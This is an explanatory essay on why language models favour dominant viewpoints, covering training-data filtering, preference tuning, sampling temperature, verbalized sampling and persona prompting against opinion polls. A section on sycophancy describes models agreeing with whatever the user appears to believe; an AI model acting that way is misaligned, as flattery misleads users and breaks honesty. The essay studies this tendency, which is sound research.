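# How language models favour dominant viewpoints, and whether prompting for other perspectives recovers the rest

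## What it means for an answer to favour a dominant viewpoint

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models, and people ask the chatbots many questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether a tax is fair, which laptop to buy or where to get a dog. A model often gives one answer to such a question, or leans clearly towards one, and that answer tends to be a view that already has some advantage over the alternatives. Researchers study this tendency under several names, including political bias, homogenisation and lack of pluralism. Many also test an easy remedy, which is to change the prompt (the text a user types) to ask for other points of view.

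The dog question comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder, and OpenAI gives one reply as an example to follow and another as an example of a mistake. The mistaken reply calls adoption "often considered the better choice" and cites the number of animals in shelters, the harm of breeding more dogs, and the conduct of some commercial breeders. These are respectable points, but someone who read only that reply would not learn that a good breeder can vouch for a puppy's health history, or that a person who needs a service dog may have good reason to go to a breeder. The preferred reply covers both options and the drawbacks of each.

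Many people hold the missing view. In an older Associated Press-Petside.com poll, reported by the Press Herald, 54% of respondents expected to get their next dog or cat from a shelter, 23% from a breeder and 8% from a shop. Those who plan to use a shelter do not necessarily think breeders are worse. Purdue University's *Public Perceptions of Dog Welfare, Sourcing and Breeding Regulation* (2016) surveyed US residents and found that most were neutral or unsure on whether breeding dogs for sale is socially irresponsible. "Strongly agree" was the most common response to the statement that people should be able to buy purebred dogs. The one-sided reply shows none of this disagreement and reads as smoothly as an answer to a factual question.

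### Three senses of "dominant"

The phrase "often considered" doesn't specify who holds the view, and "dominant" is vague in the same way. It can mean three different things. A dominant viewpoint may be frequent in the text a model learned from, popular with the public or with the people AI companies pay to rate answers, or profitable to whoever deploys the model.

Suppose a chain of pet shops has an assistant on its website, and the chain earns money only when a customer buys a puppy in the shop. Most web pages about getting a dog come from breeders and kennel clubs, so buying from a breeder is the most common view in text. The poll above suggests that most people would still go to a shelter. "The assistant favours the dominant view" could then mean that it recommends a breeder, a shelter or the shop, so the phrase is of little use unless the writer specifies which sense they mean.

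In real training data too, how often a view appears can differ from how many people hold it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) was an early and influential statement of this worry. It argued that even a very large sample of the web doesn't represent everybody, because internet access and participation are uneven. For example, the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filters then remove more voices. One large training set left out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, a rule that would also discard pages written by and for LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist and misogynistic views, among others, take up a larger share of English training text than of the population. They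 inferred this from who writes online and what gets filtered out, rather than by counting the opinions in the text.

*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) raises the same worry but describes minority frameworks as present in the training data and "structurally subordinated in the output". Their presence matters because a better prompt might then draw out writing that the model seldom uses. If a filter had removed a community's writing before training, no wording of a question would bring it back.

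### How an answer takes shape

A model's answer passes through several hands, and a view can gain its advantage at any stage.

Training begins with text prediction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's predictions are close to random. With each example the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely and most other words do not. At this stage, how often something appears in the text affects how likely the model is to produce it. A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions, so it might follow the dog question with a forum argument or an advert.

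Developers then teach the model to respond to requests by training it on examples of instructions paired with suitable replies (instruction tuning). In preference training, which follows, human or automated raters compare answers, and developers tune the model towards the ones raters prefer. OpenAI describes the work after text prediction as a way to "incorporate human choice into the model", but Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that current methods fit the model to an average preference and treat disagreement among people as noise. Human feedback can also move a model away from the opinions it learned from web text. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), models of that period trained only on web text leaned towards conservative and lower-income opinion, while those tuned on human feedback leaned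 towards liberal and higher-income opinion. Training can exaggerate a majority view as well as reproduce it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that models often "sharpen" the distribution of perspectives in their data.

The remaining stages come after training, when somebody asks a question. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents and the model draws on them as it writes. The answer then depends partly on whatever determines which pages come first, such as a search engine's ranking.

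The operator of the service also supplies a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. It is easier to put a commercial interest into an answer at this stage than at any other. (OpenAI uses "system" only for its own instructions and calls its customers' instructions "developer" messages.) In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant whether it believes in affirmative action. By default, the assistant should decline to take a side and offer to explain several. If a developer has told it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it should answer "No" and argue the point, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know why. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers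 to follow the same principle but does not require them to.

The last step is choosing the words. The model gives every candidate for the next word a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model about to name its recommendation gives "shelter" 70%, "breeder" 20% and "neither" 10%. At a temperature of 1, those figures stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. At a low temperature, even a modest lean towards one answer can therefore produce that answer nearly every time. Someone who asks only once sees a single draw and can't tell what the probabilities were.

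Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did little on its own to widen the set of valid answers. This is probably because a higher temperature makes every unlikely word more probable, whether or not it leads to a sensible answer.

### Three kinds of prompt

A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no persona, group or perspective. A user who wants a different answer can ask for one in three main ways.

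A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person or a member of a group, such as "Answer as a 60-year-old sheep farmer in Wales." The user describes the person, and the model has to work out that person's opinion. The model can easily get this wrong, since Welsh sheep farmers presumably disagree with one another.

A perspective prompt names a position, country, school of thought or criterion without asking the model to role-play. An example is "Judge the choice only by how predictable the dog's health and temperament will be." Here the user supplies the standard, and the model only has to apply it. Under OpenAI's guidance, its models should generally agree to argue from any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks, such as making the case for limiting city buildings to three storeys.

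A diversity instruction is a request for different views that doesn't name any, such as "Give me several different views on this." It suits a user who does not know what the other views are. But the model decides which views to include, so an opinion missing from the default answer may well be missing from the list too.

### Range and fidelity

We can judge whether any of these prompts has worked by measuring range and fidelity. Range is the number of distinct views in a set of answers. Fidelity is how closely the answers given for a group match what its members say, including where they disagree with one another. Increasing one doesn't necessarily increase the other, though people often speak as if it does.

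*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In this hypothetical case, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. This table compares the model's default answers over many runs with its answers after a diversity instruction. The model's shares are also hypothetical.

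| Position | Residents | Default answers | After a diversity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Expand with exemptions | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Keep current access | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Close every street to cars | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Reopen all car-free streets | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The range has grown from two views to five. Fidelity can be compared by adding up the gaps between model and residents in each row and halving the total. This gives the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two columns to match. The default answers are 30 points away from the residents and the varied answers are 40 points away. The instruction recovered a real view that had been missing, but it also added two that nobody in the city holds and gave all five the same weight.

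Fidelity can also improve while the range stays the same. If a model splits its answers equally among the three real positions, and a better prompt moves them to the true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, fidelity becomes perfect with the range still at three. When a group largely agrees, a faithful set of answers will be narrow, and a prompt that drew ten opinions from the model would make it less faithful.

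Wu and Bodhwani write the standard for this kind of match as

*P*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *P*<sub>H</sub>(*y* | *x*, *g*)

which means that, for a question *x* and a group *g*, the model should give each answer *y* about as often as people in the group do. The *g* is easy to overlook. Take two groups of equal size, one in which 80% favour a proposal and one in which 20% do, and a model that gets them exactly the wrong way round. Across the whole population it reports 50% support, which is perfectly accurate, yet it is 60 points out for each group. A claim that a model represents "the public" therefore tells us very little about how it will represent farmers, or Muslims, or the over-65s. Persona prompts carry a particular risk here, because models asked to simulate demographic groups tend towards stereotypes, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*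 (2026) notes. An answer can change a great deal when the prompt names a group and still be a caricature of it.

### When the common view is the right answer

Favouring the dominant viewpoint is sometimes right. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the standard answer, and a survey of alternatives would be false balance. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. When several answers are reasonable, giving only one can mislead.

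The distinction is useful, but the second half of the definition of "correct" is hard to accept as it stands, because overwhelming majorities have been wrong before and the influence of agreement is what is in question. OpenAI's guidance has a similar problem. It tells models to give each position attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but does not specify which should count for more when a popular belief has weak evidence behind it.

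Values and matters of taste are clearer cases. OpenAI wants its models to give context and differing perspectives on euthanasia without taking a stance, and to respect a user's fondness for anchovy ice cream. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so a model asked whether slavery should be legal should say plainly that slavery is wrong. Disputed evidence is harder because a reader needs to know both that experts disagree and how lopsided the disagreement is.

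An answer can be needlessly narrow even when the fact is settled. There are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes, yet the models that Kirsten and colleagues tested kept returning Euclid's. Euclid's proof is correct, and it is probably the best one to give someone who just wants a proof, but a student learning how proofs work could benefit from seeing some of the others. Giving one reader the textbook example does no harm, but if millions of people receive the same one, they will gradually forget the alternatives.

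### Agreeing with the user is a different problem

Models also tend to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as agreement regardless of validity. Preference training can make it worse, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with a lean towards dominant views, but a default lean is present before the user has expressed any opinion. A sycophantic model adopts the user's view, even if it is unpopular. For example, a model with a default lean might recommend shelters to everyone, whereas a sycophantic one would recommend shelters to shelter volunteers and breeders to breeders.

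A researcher can test whether a model favours a viewpoint or is agreeing with the user by keeping the question fixed and varying only the opinion that the user states. Persona prompts need equally careful wording. "Answer as a collie breeder" is a request for a breeder's view, but "I'm a collie breeder, what do you think?" may well produce the same paragraph in praise of breeders. The researcher then can't tell whether the model has represented a breeder's view or flattered the user.

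## How training turns common views into default answers

### Which text gets in

Developers take most of a base model's training text from web crawls, which are copies of pages that a program collects by following links. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl. Training sets such as FineWeb are versions of it with clutter such as menus, spam and duplicated pages filtered out. How often a view appears in the training text therefore depends on who publishes web pages and which pages developers discard.

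Cleaning often begins with filtering by language. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) used a classifier to remove non-English documents from a large collection of openly licensed text. This kind of filtering leaves nearly all the text in English, whatever the share was on the web, and removes local knowledge that people have written down only in other languages.

The language of a dataset affects which countries it represents most. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) matched the captions in several image collections to countries. English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries, while Japanese captions referred most often to Japan. Captions are a special kind of text, and the pattern may be weaker in longer writing. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States ranked first in four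 caption collections, with 14% to 21% of the places it could identify, but Iceland ranked first in another, which the paper suggests may be due to repeated content or a quirk of the collection process.

Developers then filter pages using rules of thumb. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, at least two very common words of its language, and no more than one symbol for every ten words. These rules don't consider the views on a page, but they will remove a page that contains only a two-sentence opinion.

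Quality classifiers, small models that score each page by its resemblance to examples the developers consider good, are more selective. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested the one used for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on articles from American high-school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not track factual accuracy. The paper concluded that such filters favour writing by "a narrow, powerful sector of society". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the list of banned words Bender and colleagues had criticised, which was used to filter the C4 training set, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

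Newer filters use different examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier from DataComp-LM, a project for comparing training sets. The classifier's good examples are synthetic instructions and answers, plus top-voted answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad examples are random web pages. The developers keep the highest-scoring documents, so popularity on Reddit influences what text a model is trained on at a stage where one would expect only frequency to count, long before any company pays people to rate answers. *FLUX* (2026) adds that such filters accept or reject whole documents, so they lose good passages on otherwise messy pages.

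*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) measured how lopsided the remaining text is by counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents in four datasets for text prediction and two for the later stages of training.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Text prediction | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
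| RefinedWeb | Text prediction | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma3 | Text prediction | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino3 | Text prediction | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT3 | Instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO3 | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The paper reports an average of about three left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The ratio rises from roughly two to one in the web text to five or six to one in the later material, although two datasets are a small sample. The result also appears to conflict with Stanford HAI's report that models trained only on web text leaned towards conservative opinion. The two studies used different data and measures, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer a model's opinions directly from a count of documents.

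The mix of views in training data can also shift without anyone changing their mind. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media through the English part of FineWeb, crawl by crawl. In a crawl from mid-2014, government-controlled outlets supplied 31% of the state-media pages, and editorially independent outlets supplied most of the rest. By mid-2020, the controlled outlets supplied 69%. Over the same period, state media fell from about 0.4% of all pages to about 0.2%. On these rounded figures, the controlled outlets barely grew as a share of all pages, and their share of state-media pages rose because pages from the independent outlets had largely disappeared.

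### What prediction alone would do

Suppose that 70% of the passages written on some question take one view, 25% take a second and 5% take a third. A model trained to predict this text gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match those shares. The penalty for each passage is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the view in that passage. A model that gives the three views 70%, 25% and 5% has an average penalty of 0.75, using natural logarithms. A model that puts 98% on the first view and 1% on each of the others averages 1.40, because its penalty on every minority passage is large. A model that had learned the shares perfectly would therefore express the 5% view in one answer out of twenty.

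That is already rare enough to miss. Someone who asked such a model the same question twenty times would have a 36% chance of never seeing the 5% view. If the software always took the likeliest answer, as it does at a temperature of zero, nobody would ever see either of the minority views. (This treats each view as a single choice. Real models choose word by word, which complicates the arithmetic without changing the point.)

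Text prediction can therefore explain why minority views are rare, but not why they are often much rarer in a chatbot's answers than in the text the model learned from. For example, when Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model to name a US state, about 95% of its answers were California and nearly all the rest were Texas. Although people write about California a lot, it makes up less than 95% of their mentions of US states.

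### How a taste for the familiar sharpens the shares

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters share these tendencies, they will favour the more familiar wording when two answers are equally good, and preference training will pass that bias on to the model.

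Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula for the score that an answer *y* receives:

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* log *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y*)

Here *u* is the answer's real merit, and *P*<sub>base</sub> is the base model's probability of producing it, which stands in for how familiar it is. The number *α* is the weight raters give to familiarity. If *α* is zero, they judge on merit alone.

Preference training looks for the probabilities *P*<sub>tuned</sub> that produce the highest average score, minus a charge for moving away from the base model. Developers include the charge so that the model does not drift into nonsense that happens to score well. For each answer, the quantity to average is

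*r*(*y*) − *β* log [*P*<sub>tuned</sub>(*y*) / *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y*)]

where *β* sets the size of the charge. At the best solution this quantity must be the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could gain by moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for *P*<sub>tuned</sub> gives

*P*<sub>tuned</sub>(*y*) ∝ *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

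where ∝ means "in proportion to". Putting in the formula for *r* turns the familiarity term into another power of *P*<sub>base</sub>:

*P*<sub>tuned</sub>(*y*) ∝ *P*<sub>base</sub>(*y*)<sup>*γ*</sup> × exp(*u*(*y*)/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

When the answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the base probability raised to the power *γ*, which is greater than one whenever raters have any taste for the familiar. At a power of two, where *α* and *β* are equal, the three views from the earlier example come out like this:

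| View | Share in the text | Share squared | After tuning (*γ* = 2) | After tuning (*γ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4900 | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| Second | 25% | 0.0625 | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Third | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The third view has fallen from one answer in 20 to about one in 220, although no rater objected to it. It could still become as common as the first view, but it would need an advantage in merit of about 5.3*β*, twice what it would need if raters ignored familiarity.

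Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, so in this simple model a user could undo this by setting the temperature to 2. Real models can be far more lopsided. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the gap between the top two options was so large that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

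Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters prefer familiar answers using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more familiar than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

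They then sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets and used five base models to measure which answer in each pair was more probable. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This second test is weaker because it doesn't hold correctness constant, so the more probable answers may have been better. Also, GPT-4 did the rating in one of the four datasets, so those ratings tell us little about human psychology.

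I would put more weight on the HelpSteer result, but it leaves two gaps.

The estimate of *α* uses the average probability per word, but the derivation uses the probability of a whole answer, so *γ* can't be calculated by putting 0.57 into the formula. The test also measured only a preference for familiar text. That preference may plausibly extend to familiar opinions or common arguments, but these data don't test whether it does.

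### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt. The user asks for several responses, for example five, each with a numerical probability. They reason that a tuned model will give its most likely reply to any prompt, so the user should ask for something whose most likely reply is itself varied. Asking for a coffee joke produced the same pun about a mugging five times out of five, whereas the most likely reply to a request for five coffee jokes contains five different jokes.

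The table compares three ways of asking. A text-comparison program measures how similar each pair of answers is, and the diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity. The last row covers 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, and gives the share of those correct answers that appeared in 100 responses.

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
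|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Correct answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Verbalized sampling had the best result in every row, and accuracy on the factual questions fell only from 100% to 96%. But most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well accounts for around 40% of the gain on stories and about 5% of the gain in coverage. The method also uses more computing per request, and larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from it as smaller ones.

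Later tests suggest that asking for probabilities does little to widen the range of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the valid ones with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. But verbalized sampling puts its instruction in the system prompt, and a plain request placed there covered only 76%, so the instruction's position seems to matter more than whether it mentions probabilities. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also got more diverse answers by requesting several in one pass than by repeating the request. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods for varying a small set of answers soon produce repeats, which makes them less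 useful to people who need dozens of ideas.

Fidelity is a separate matter, and probabilities are more clearly useful for it. A plain list gives every view the same weight, which was the problem with the diversity instruction in the car-free streets example. Probabilities could correct this if they were accurate, but accuracy depends on which distribution they are meant to match. Zhang and colleagues aim to recover the base model's distribution. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the figures closely followed how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public training set. This is fidelity to web text, so if the text over-represents California, the method will too, even when applied perfectly.

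Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with people's, using 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They asked the model to answer each question as 100 different personas. The combined answers were 46 points away from the real results, by the same measure used for the default answers about car-free streets, which were 30 points away. When they instead asked the model, once per question and without personas, what percentage of the public would choose each option, the error fell to 22 points. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, their error was 34 points, compared with 49 for the personas.

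They call this a split between a model's knowledge and its behaviour. In practice, telling a model to avoid its most common answer may only move it to the next most common one. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question worked better, cutting the personas' error from 46 points to 36. These results don't show that the model's estimates would be good for a group that pollsters have never surveyed, and nobody could check those estimates.

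### Base and tuned models where people disagree

If tuning makes a model give common answers even more often, it should worsen the model's predictions most on questions that divide people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimBench* on 13 pairs of models, each a base model and its tuned version. They combined 20 datasets of human answers on subjects from moral dilemmas to political attitudes, and scored each model on how well it predicted the spread of answers. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than giving every option equal probability.

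They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The improvement shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score. The 70/25/5 split has an entropy of 0.68, so tuning would still tend to help on a question like that. The 50/30/20 split over car-free streets has an entropy of 0.94, well inside the range where tuning lowers the score.

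A further analysis separated two effects of tuning. Better instruction-following raised the average score by about 6.5 points, while narrower answers lowered it by about 1.7, so the tuned models gained overall.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages, using the method that suited each kind best. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may therefore come from how they were measured. Stating percentages is also close to verbalized sampling, and the tuned models still did worse on the most divisive questions. Their default answers would presumably have done even worse.

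Hu and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require biased raters. Text prediction averages its penalty over what people wrote, so a model is penalised for every view it neglects. Preference training averages over the model's own answers, so a model that never voices an acceptable view isn't directly penalised for leaving it out. This is a reasonable account of how training works in practice. But by the derivation above, if raters ignored familiarity and the answers were equally good, the best solution would keep the base model's shares exactly. The explanation must therefore rely on training stopping short of that solution, or on raters really liking some answers more than others.

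### Evidence against the sharpening account

The main problem with Zhang and colleagues' account is that much of the narrowing happens before raters compare any replies. They measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on example replies, brought that down to 20.8%, and preference training then brought it down to 10.8%.

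Jang and colleagues found the same progression in OLMo 2, another open model family. They told each version to draw its answers from a stated distribution and measured how far the answers were from it. The error was 24 points for the base model, 32 after instruction tuning, 41 after preference training and 44 after a last stage that rewards answers a program can check. A version of Mistral whose developers describe no preference training also did much worse than its base model, with an error of 45 points against 20. The taste for the familiar may therefore add to the narrowing, but it can't be the only cause. More training does not always increase the error, and a Qwen model trained on a great deal of extra computer code was no worse than the original. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also names the tuning stages as a likely cause, because changes to sampling and prompts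 were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. It adds that the narrowing can be useful in code, where models more often settle on an efficient solution.

Tuning does not seem to erase what a model knows about how people differ. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of population statistics on 94 tasks, and the tuned version matched or beat the base model in all six model families. This fits Jang and colleagues' distinction between what a model knows and what it does, and it counts against the claim that minority views are gone after tuning.

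Not every kind of tuning narrows a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the 70/25/5 split this is 0.7² + 0.25² + 0.05², or about 56%. For the sharpened 88/11/0.5 split it is 79%, so the tuned model's answers match 1.4 times as often as they should. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough further training on the survey answers, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' answers varied too much at first, and training on human solutions reduced that variety.

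They also prove that the gap in this measure can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human answers and the model's, a standard measure of how badly the model predicts the human answers. A model that predicts human answers almost perfectly must therefore be almost exactly as varied as people are. But a model can be as varied as people and still predict their answers badly. If it gave 70% to the least common view and 5% to the most common, it would repeat itself exactly as often as people do while favouring the view they hold least.

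This does not refute the derivation, which concerns preference training, because Skobelev and colleagues trained their models on people's actual answers. They accept that the pressures in preference training would remain no matter how much preference data a developer collected. Their result shows that the narrowing depends on what developers train a model to match. Some developers are already trying other targets, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that train on several valid answers to the same prompt, or that keep good but rare answers when choosing examples for preference training.

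## Opinion polls: whose answers models give, and what naming a group or country changes

Skobelev and colleagues trained models on people's survey answers. Researchers can also use such answers to test models without that training. Pollsters have already asked carefully chosen samples of the public thousands of questions, so researchers can ask a model the same questions and see whose answers it matches most closely.

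### Scoring a model against a poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this for the United States in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew had also recorded details such as each respondent's age, religion, income and politics, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered.

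One poll question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability a model gave each option, left out "refused", and rescaled the rest to total 100%. In one example, they told text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to answer as a Democrat. It gave 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount", and almost nothing to the other two options. The table compares those figures with a hypothetical group of people.

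| Answer | Group | Model | Group, running total | Model, running total | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| A fair amount | 25% | 45% | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Not too much | 10% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 5 |
| Not at all | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 25 points, or 0.25. This is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two columns to match. The furthest possible move is three steps, from one end to the other, so the model's score is 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. With *N* options and a distance of *W*, the score is

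1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

averaged over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Counting steps matters because the options have an order. Suppose everyone in a group answered "a great deal". A model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all" would both be 100 points out by the total variation distance, the measure used for the car-free streets. When steps are counted, they score 0.67 and 0.

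The scores can look better than they are. Against the group in the table, a model that picked answers at random would score 0.70. One that always answered "a great deal" would score 0.80, although 40% of the group gave a different answer. A score therefore means little without another to compare it with. Santurkar and colleagues provided comparisons by scoring groups of people against one another.

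### Whose answers the models gave by default

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All nine date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are dated, but they shaped much of the later work. Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

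The base models came closest to people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes, the shift that Stanford HAI described. The raters are an obvious possible cause, since OpenAI's were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. But AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always have this effect. Every model also matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly, which raters can't explain in the base models because those models had no raters.

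The most heavily tuned model, text-davinci-003, gave one option a probability above 99% on most questions, and its approval of Joe Biden, then president, was also above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers were closer to an exaggerated version of liberal opinion, in which nearly all liberals gave the most popular liberal answer, than to what liberals really said. Looking only at its most probable answers would make it look like an excellent representative of Democrats, but it left out the Democrats who disagree with their party's majority.

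These models were not liberal on every subject. On religion, even text-davinci-003 gave answers closest to those of conservatives. A single label for a model's politics can therefore mislead someone asking about a particular subject.

### Telling the model to answer as a group member

Santurkar and colleagues then tried persona prompts for 22 groups, such as Republicans and Southerners, on 500 of the most divisive questions. They presented the persona in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever worked best. This is generous to persona prompting, because an ordinary user has no poll to show which wording works best.

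Even so, the improvement was modest. All the models except the smallest, ada, moved closer to the named groups, but usually by a similar amount for each group, so the groups that a model had matched worst by default were still matched less well than others.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas, its answers also matched Pew's results poorly. Hu and colleagues found that tuning does harm on divisive questions, where a persona prompt would be most useful.

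### Naming a country and translating the question

OpinionQA covers only Americans. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs around the world. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested one of the company's models.

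They scored similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each set of answers with the average of the two. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options, so it treats "agree" and "strongly disagree" as equally far from "strongly agree".

By default, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But even the most similar country's answers can differ greatly from the model's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model was closest to Americans, yet it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans chose it. Among Turks and Russians, the figures were 49% and 83%.

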